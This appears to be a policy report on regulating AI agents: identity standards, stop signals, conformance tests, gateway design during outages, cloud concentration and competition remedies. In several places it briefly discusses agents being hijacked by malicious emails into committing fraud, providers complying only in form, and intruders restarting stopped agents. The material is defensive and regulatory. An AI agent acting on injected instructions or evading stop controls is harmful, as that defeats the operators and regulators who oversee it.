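In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mention another standard, SCIM, as a potential way to revoke agents' identities across systems. SCIM creates, changes and removes accounts, so it could stop B from accepting the refund agent again the next day. Removing the account would not necessarily end a task already under way.

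### What NIST has produced

In a draft paper from 5 February 2026, Booth and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, propose a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST would build examples in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The draft covers identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and data tracking. NIST took comments on the draft until 2 April. The draft doesn't set a date for the guide.

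The project's first phase covers only agents inside organisations, where staff control both the agents and the systems they use. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones website owners need help with. The draft's list of standards also omits Shared Signals, although Booth and colleagues invited suggestions for other standards.

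Twelve days later NIST launched a broader programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to support industry-led standards, help open protocols work together and research agent identity. Its guidelines are voluntary, and its aims include wider adoption of agents and American technological dominance, so it is unlikely to produce a rulebook for regulators.

The outputs so far are uneven. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they give federal agencies and cloud providers recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines cover tokens in general, but they will be useful for agents. NIST staff have also started a series of posts on agent identity. The first, *Back to the Future*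 (Fisher, 2026), advises organisations to check their existing identity systems against current standards before adding more agents, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

NIST is further behind on security controls. It maintains a large catalogue of controls for federal computer systems and is preparing "overlays", which select and adapt controls for particular kinds of AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the first public draft would appear in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Three weeks later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an annotated outline for AI that makes predictions. The overlays for single agents and groups of agents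 were still proposals.

The most directly relevant document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, building ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would have given the Hugging Face staff someone to contact, if they had known whose agents had attacked them.

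Legislators should be careful about borrowing the document's definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If a malicious email hijacks an agent and makes it commit fraud, the agent is following an attacker's instructions, so the fraud would not count as a control incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, read literally, would cover it. A provider subject to rules based on both texts would have to classify its incidents in two ways.

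### Naming a standard or setting an outcome

A law could require every provider to support a named standard, such as Shared Signals. Or it could set an outcome, such as stopping an agent within 60 seconds, and let providers choose the method. American telephone law took the first approach with STIR/SHAKEN, which gave carriers a common format but didn't work on older networks.

Named standards also go out of date. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, MCP's July revision removed the session number that earlier versions attached to requests. It also marked MCP's own logging feature for retirement after twelve months. A statute passed in early 2026 requiring providers to record MCP session numbers would have been obsolete by August.

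Another danger is relying on a standard that doesn't exist yet, as the European Union did. Under its AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards took longer than planned, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

An outcome rule avoids both problems and is easier to justify to the public, because people want providers to stop an agent within a maximum time. But A and B could each stop an agent on their own platform in 60 seconds and still be unable to exchange a message about the 400 refunds. An outcome rule is therefore enough for duties that one firm can perform alone, but duties that depend on another firm's cooperation also need a standard format.

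The statute should probably define the required outcome and leave the formats to a list that the regulator can revise. A provider that used a listed format would be presumed to comply, as under EU law. A provider with a different design could keep it, but would have to translate its messages for everyone else and prove that it met the same deadline. When the regulator replaces a format, it should accept both the old and new versions for at least a year. MCP's maintainers already promise to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for retirement and removing it, according to mcp.directory.

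### Whether large vendors write the rules

*Linux Foundation launches Agentic AI open standards hub* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members of the Agentic AI Foundation. Critics can reasonably suspect that these companies will favour designs that suit their own gateways. The companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting, which a small security firm or consumer group usually can't.

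Defenders of open protocols reply that anyone may read and use MCP without paying a rival for permission. The July revision strengthens their case by making it cheaper for a small supplier to run a service. An MCP server running over the internet used to need specialised equipment to keep track of each client's session, but it can now run behind an ordinary load balancer, which shares out requests among machines. Open-source gateways such as agentgateway lower the cost further.

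The reply is persuasive mainly for the formats that vendors have chosen to write. A large provider gains from a common format for tool calls because it makes its platform more useful. It gains much less from a procedure that obliges it to obey a competitor's stop signal or tell a regulator how many refunds went out late, and the existing standards leave out these steps. The omission need not be deliberate, since companies tend to work first on what their customers will pay for.

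Legislators should decide the duties themselves and leave the formats to the standards bodies. They could refuse to list any format that firms must pay to use or that lacks a free set of tests. If no industry group produced a suitable format by a set date, the regulator could commission one.

### Testing for real compliance

A conformance test checks whether a product follows a standard. According to mcp.directory, MCP's maintainers now require test cases before they finalize a proposed change to the standard. This should reduce misunderstandings between suppliers, but a product can send correctly formatted messages and still fail to act on the ones it receives.

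A regulator could test behaviour by running a small provider of its own that exchanges harmless tasks with real ones. It would send each provider a mixture of messages:

- a valid stop signal, after which the task should end within 60 seconds
- a signal with a forged signature, which should have no effect
- a signal about one agent, which should leave the deployer's other agents running

Rejecting forged stop signals matters as much as obeying valid ones. A provider that stopped an agent whenever anyone asked would pass a test that measured only speed, but it would let a rival or a vandal shut down its customers' agents.

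Between tests, the regulator should look for signs that a provider complies only in form. A provider might confirm every stop signal within a second while the payments company's records show refunds continuing for ten minutes. It might support stop signals but leave them off by default, so that few deployers use them. The regulator would need to count the agents covered by the signals, because counting the providers that advertise the feature would be as uninformative as relying on carriers' claims to sign their calls.

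Logs can also meet a rule's requirements without serving its purpose. If an agent signs in as an employee, the log entry is complete but names the employee instead of the agent. Comments to NIST published by the OpenID Foundation (2026) report that members of the drafting group have seen this practice at private equity firms.

The simplest ongoing check is to compare two providers' logs. If provider A recorded 10,000 calls to provider B in a month and B's log contained matching trace numbers for only 9,200, the other 800 calls, or 8%, would need an explanation. Some would be ordinary faults, such as calls that failed before reaching B. But if the missing calls came mostly from a few deployers, or mostly involved payments, the regulator would know where to look first.

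## Limiting the risks of relying on a few providers

Common standards let one rule cover many providers, but most companies will probably still buy their agents' identities and gateways from a few large firms. A law that sends more agents through these services makes a failure at any one provider more harmful. A provider might suffer an outage or a breach, make it hard for customers to leave, or use its position against competitors.

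### How concentrated the market is

Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon received 26% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. No other company received more than 4% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). The three leaders' combined 61% was slightly below the firm's estimate of 63% for a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

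These figures are a poor measure of who controls agents, because an AI company that rents thousands of chips to train one model can outspend a thousand companies that each run an agent to handle refunds.

Market shares for agent identity and gateway services are much harder to establish. These services are new, and calculating Microsoft's share from its 50 million registered agents would require comparable counts from its competitors. Companies also mix suppliers, for example by using Microsoft's directory with Google's gateway, so each service needs its own figure. Identity may be more concentrated than cloud hosting, because a company that already manages its staff accounts in one directory has a good reason to add its agents there.

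A regulator could find out how much customers rely on each provider by asking it how many agent identities were active in a month, how many calls its gateway carried, and how many of its customers were hospitals, banks or utilities. The types of customer matter because a provider with 10% of the whole market could still serve most of one country's hospitals.

### The policy check that took down Google Cloud

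On 12 June 2025, a single fault disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, a software company whose online checkout failed that day, reproduces Google's incident report.

The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. This is roughly what a gateway does for an agent. On 29 May Google had added code for extra quota checks, without proper error handling or a setting to switch it on gradually. The code did nothing until 12 June, when a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the change to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

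Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large American region, because the restarting programs overloaded the database that held the policies. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring and could not tell what had happened.

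Google promised to copy such changes gradually in future. That makes sense for ordinary policies, but a stop order has to reach every region in under a minute. A provider could use a separate fast channel only for the ID numbers of agents to stop, and send all other changes one region at a time.

The fast channel would need its own protection against empty values. In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). A stop system with the same bug could shut down every agent on a platform.

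### Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft

Amazon's outage of 19–20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of a database service in Northern Virginia. One copy was delayed and applied an old list of addresses. Another copy then deleted that list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

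Many other Amazon services depend on this database, including the one that issues temporary access tokens. The token service had errors for 88 minutes overnight and another 88 the next morning. Some customers in other parts of the world also had trouble, because a data service they used looked up their credentials in Virginia. A company that had avoided Virginia could therefore still depend on it without knowing.

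Short-lived tokens make this kind of dependence worse. If a token service failed completely for 88 minutes, every one-hour token would expire before the service recovered, and every agent using one would lose access. If tokens lasted 28 hours, only about 5% would expire during the outage (88 of 1,680 minutes). A law that required very short-lived tokens so that officials could stop agents quickly would also make well-behaved agents more vulnerable to outages.

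Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 lasted about six hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. In its report, Cloudflare attributed the outage to a file used by its bot detection, which scores visitors by how likely they are to be software. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit. On newer servers, the program crashed and visitors got error pages. On older servers, traffic continued but every visitor received a score of zero, so websites that blocked visitors with low scores also blocked real people.

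A larger outage began a year later, on the afternoon of 12 November 2026, when many Microsoft 365 customers lost email and other services. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the company's network gateway servers, which are unrelated to agent gateways. The defect emerged when maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three. It lists its Copilot assistant and its security product Defender among the affected services, but not Entra.

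### How downtime adds up

An agent may need an identity service, a gateway and a model all working at once. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent can work for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997, or 99.7% of the time.

The remaining 0.3% is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with just under 9 hours for one service. Microsoft's November outage caused almost that much downtime in a single day.

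A second gateway that takes over when the first fails can nearly eliminate the gateway's share of the downtime. If the two fail independently, both will be down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in the cloud that hosts them, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. Downtime with two gateways therefore depends far more on shared causes of failure than on the reliability of either gateway.

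### When the checking service is down

A gateway that fails closed blocks all traffic when its checks stop working, and one that fails open lets the traffic through unchecked. After the June outage, Google chose to make Service Control fail open. This is reasonable for quotas, because a customer that exceeds its allowance for an hour does little harm. An agent gateway that failed open would suspend every safety rule during an outage.

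Failing closed can also cause outages. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). The models still worked, but requests could not get past the overloaded filter.

The refund agent shows how the two costs compare. Suppose an hour without it costs the company $500 in delays and staff time, an attacker hijacks it in one hour out of 10,000, and a hijacked agent with no gateway pays out $810,000 an hour.

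| Setting during an outage | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Fail closed | $500 |
| Fail open, hijacking as rare as usual | $81 |
| Fail open, chance of hijacking rises to 1 in 100 | $8,100 |
| Fail open, same higher chance, $5,000 limit enforced by the runtime | At most $50 |

A gateway that fails open lets requests through unchecked during an outage, which is dangerous if attackers take advantage of it. They can read about the outage in the news, and some could cause one by flooding the gateway with traffic. People who write safety rules will therefore usually want a gateway to fail closed, blocking requests until it recovers. But a simple limit that still works without the gateway removes most of the danger of failing open, at least for an agent that does its damage in small payments.

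A hospital may reasonably want its agent to keep working when the cloud gateway fails. If the agent orders medicines, blocking every order for six hours could injure patients, while the chance of a hijacking in those hours is small. The hospital could let the agent look up stock and repeat existing prescriptions within fixed doses, and have a pharmacist approve everything else. The law should therefore set the default by type of action. Payments and deletions would be blocked during an outage, and critical services could register exceptions in advance.

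If a gateway fails open, an agent that officials had stopped could start working again, so a stop has to remove the agent's credentials as well as block its traffic. Whether it fails open or closed, the gateway will record nothing while it is down, so the runtime should keep its own record and send it in later.

A fallback for a failed check also helps only if the system detects the failure. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking component if it didn't respond. During the October outage, the component responded, but with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

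### Fallbacks that work on the day

Google's London region lost power in October 2026 despite several backups. One of two power feeds to a data centre was out of use for repairs when a cable fault cut the other. The backup generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on the disconnected feed and treated the supply as healthy. The batteries ran out within minutes. Haranas reports that the disruption lasted just over six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals. Staff at the site now practise the emergency procedure twice every shift.

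Some customers had arranged to switch to neighbouring data centres, but so many switched at once that capacity ran out. Agents could face the same shortage on a larger scale. If all of Amazon's customers moved to Microsoft and Google, and spending is a rough guide to load, those two firms would have to handle about 74% more work (26 ÷ 35). CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a warning from the monitoring company ThousandEyes that AI models run on scarce, specialised hardware, so providers cannot add capacity for them as quickly as for ordinary websites.

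A law could require deployers of critical agents to turn off their main gateway for a day twice a year and keep working without it. Some would switch to a second provider and others to manual procedures. A second provider costs more because the deployer has to keep a duplicate set of identities and rules up to date and pay for capacity it rarely uses. It also gives hackers a second place to break in. Manual procedures cost less and don't depend on any cloud, but they work only while enough staff still know how to do the job.

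### Two failures in Microsoft's identity systems

An identity provider signs access tokens with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can create tokens that look genuine. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The intrusion affected more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that it was preventable.

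The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business email too. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and should have retired it long before. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual procedure caused an outage, so its attempt to avoid outages increased the risk of a break-in. It never established how the hackers got the key.

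The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed email logs, which Microsoft included only in its more expensive licences at the time but later gave to more customers. Rules for AI agents should require providers to include in their basic service any log that can reveal the provider's own breach. Otherwise, customers who can't afford the log would have to rely on the provider to notice the breach.

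The second failure could have reached further, although it is not known to have led to any theft. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra (CVE-2025-55241). Microsoft's services used special tokens to communicate with each other, and an older interface did not properly check which customer a token came from. An attacker could have posed as any user, including the most powerful administrators, at almost any organisation that used Entra. The victim's logs would have shown very little. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and said it had found no sign of abuse.

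Entra now holds agent identities too. An intruder with an administrator's powers could restart stopped agents, register new ones and relax the policies on the rest, all under a legitimate person's name. The intruder would then be using a control built for the authorities, as with the wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon reached.

Providers could limit the damage from a stolen signing key by dividing their customers among many keys. If a provider divided them evenly among 100 keys, one stolen key should expose about 1% of customers. But both Microsoft cases involved systems that accepted tokens they should have rejected, so this division helps only if every service enforces it. Regulators could have testers regularly check whether one customer's token works on another customer's systems. For a few dangerous steps, such as restarting an agent that officials have stopped, the law could also require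 a second signature from outside the provider.

More keys mean more work and more chances of an outage when the provider replaces them. Requiring a second signature slows urgent repairs. Neither measure protects a deployer whose own administrator's password has been stolen, though that breach would normally affect only one organisation.

### Whether mandatory gateways would entrench the large clouds

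A company that has to use a gateway will probably turn on the one its cloud provider already offers. The company's rules, agent registrations and logs then build up in that provider's format, and each makes switching providers harder.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that cloud customers already had trouble switching providers. Its inquiry, which ended in July 2025, estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete for customers who wanted to run Microsoft software. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which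 would let it set rules of conduct for each firm, and the CMA planned to consider this in early 2026. The inquiry didn't examine agent gateways, but a gateway that works only with its owner's formats would add to the technical differences between clouds.

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers leave with at most two months' notice, to help them switch providers, normally within 30 days, and to hand over their data in a usable form. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

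These rights should help, but moving data is only part of the cost for a company with agents. Suppose it has 300 gateway rules, and rewriting and testing each one for a new provider takes two hours at $80 an hour. That work would cost $48,000. If the new provider were $12,000 a year cheaper, the company would need four years to recover the cost, even with no exit fee. A law that makes gateways compulsory should therefore also require providers to export rules and registry entries in a common format and import them from other providers. Providers would have to maintain the translation software, and a common format would tend to lag behind their newest features.

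The law should also let a deployer use any gateway that passes the regulator's tests, including open-source software that it runs itself. This would give smaller suppliers a market and limit the large clouds' power to raise prices. It would do less to prevent outages, because many independent gateways run on the same clouds. If a deployer put an independent gateway in front of the cloud's own instead of replacing it, the chain would have a fourth service, and expected downtime would rise from 26 to 35 hours a year. One more company would also have access to the deployer's traffic.

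Some governments are more worried about the provider's nationality than its prices, especially since the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez argues that this could cost billions of euros for an uncertain return, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models. European ownership seems more achievable for gateways, which need far less computing power than models, although an agent behind a European gateway would still stop working if its American model did.

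### Providers that police their rivals

According to the consultancy Bain, Google lets customers choose among more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude, while it centralises identity, gateways and other controls. Bain thinks this suits customers, who want a choice of models but only one set of controls. It suits Google's competitors less well, because Google sells its own models and agents, and a law could require it to log, refuse and stop theirs.

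Google could abuse this position without openly blocking anyone. It could apply stricter default filters to outside agents, take longer to approve their tools, or use the gateway's logs to learn which of a rival's products were selling well. It might also be slow to report its own agents' incidents, which would harm safety more than treating competitors unfairly would.

The closest documented case comes from internet search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The case took years to prove, and by then many rivals had lost their visitors. A rule for gateways should therefore make favouritism easy to detect.

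A regulator could send the same 1,000 harmless calls through a gateway twice, once from the gateway provider's own agent and once from a competitor's. If the gateway refused 10 calls from the provider's agent and 30 from the competitor's, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials. The provider would then have to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, such as a known weakness in the competitor's agent, so the result should lead to an inquiry, not an automatic fine.

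Separating a provider's gateway business from its model business would go further. The mildest form bars staff who run the gateway from sharing its data with staff who sell models. The strongest makes the gateway a different company, much as the British regulator Ofcom pressed BT to make Openreach, which runs its telephone and broadband lines, a legally separate business. Full separation would be expensive and would break up products that work well partly because one firm designed them all. It also wouldn't prevent outages or breaches. Internal barriers with outside audits seem a better first step, although they are hard to verify and a determined company could get round them.

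### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some of these companies because so many banks depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers that November, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of a supplier.

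The United Kingdom has similar rules, which took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, and by January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any.

EU supervisors could probably examine the agent gateways that banks use under existing law. An inspector is unlikely to find a bug like the one that crashed Google's policy check, which was in code that went unused for two weeks, but could ask whether the provider tests new code in one region before copying data to all of them. Providers pay fees for this supervision and will presumably pass them on to customers. The main gap is that the supervision covers only finance, so a hospital benefits only if it happens to use the same gateway as a bank. To protect hospitals, officials would need to extend the system to other critical sectors or create one supervisor for all of them.

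### Duties that scale with size

Every remedy described so far has a fixed cost that is easier for a large firm to absorb than a small one. If audits, drills and spare capacity cost $2 million a year, that is 20 cents per agent for a provider with 10 million agents but $100 per agent for a provider with 20,000, which may have to close. Rules meant to reduce the danger of relying on a few providers could therefore reduce the number of providers further.

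The law could make every provider keep basic records, identify its deployers and obey stop orders, and reserve the costlier duties for providers above a threshold. The threshold should depend on who a provider's customers are as well as how many agents they run, so that a small firm serving most of a country's hospitals would face all the duties. It should also count affiliated companies together, so that a large provider couldn't avoid the costlier duties by splitting itself up.

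Lighter duties for small providers may attract deployers who want less scrutiny, as small internet phone companies attracted robocallers. The basic duties limit this risk, because a fraudster at a small provider would still leave records and could still be cut off. But the small provider would have run fewer drills, so the regulator would know less about how quickly the provider could stop the fraudster's agents.
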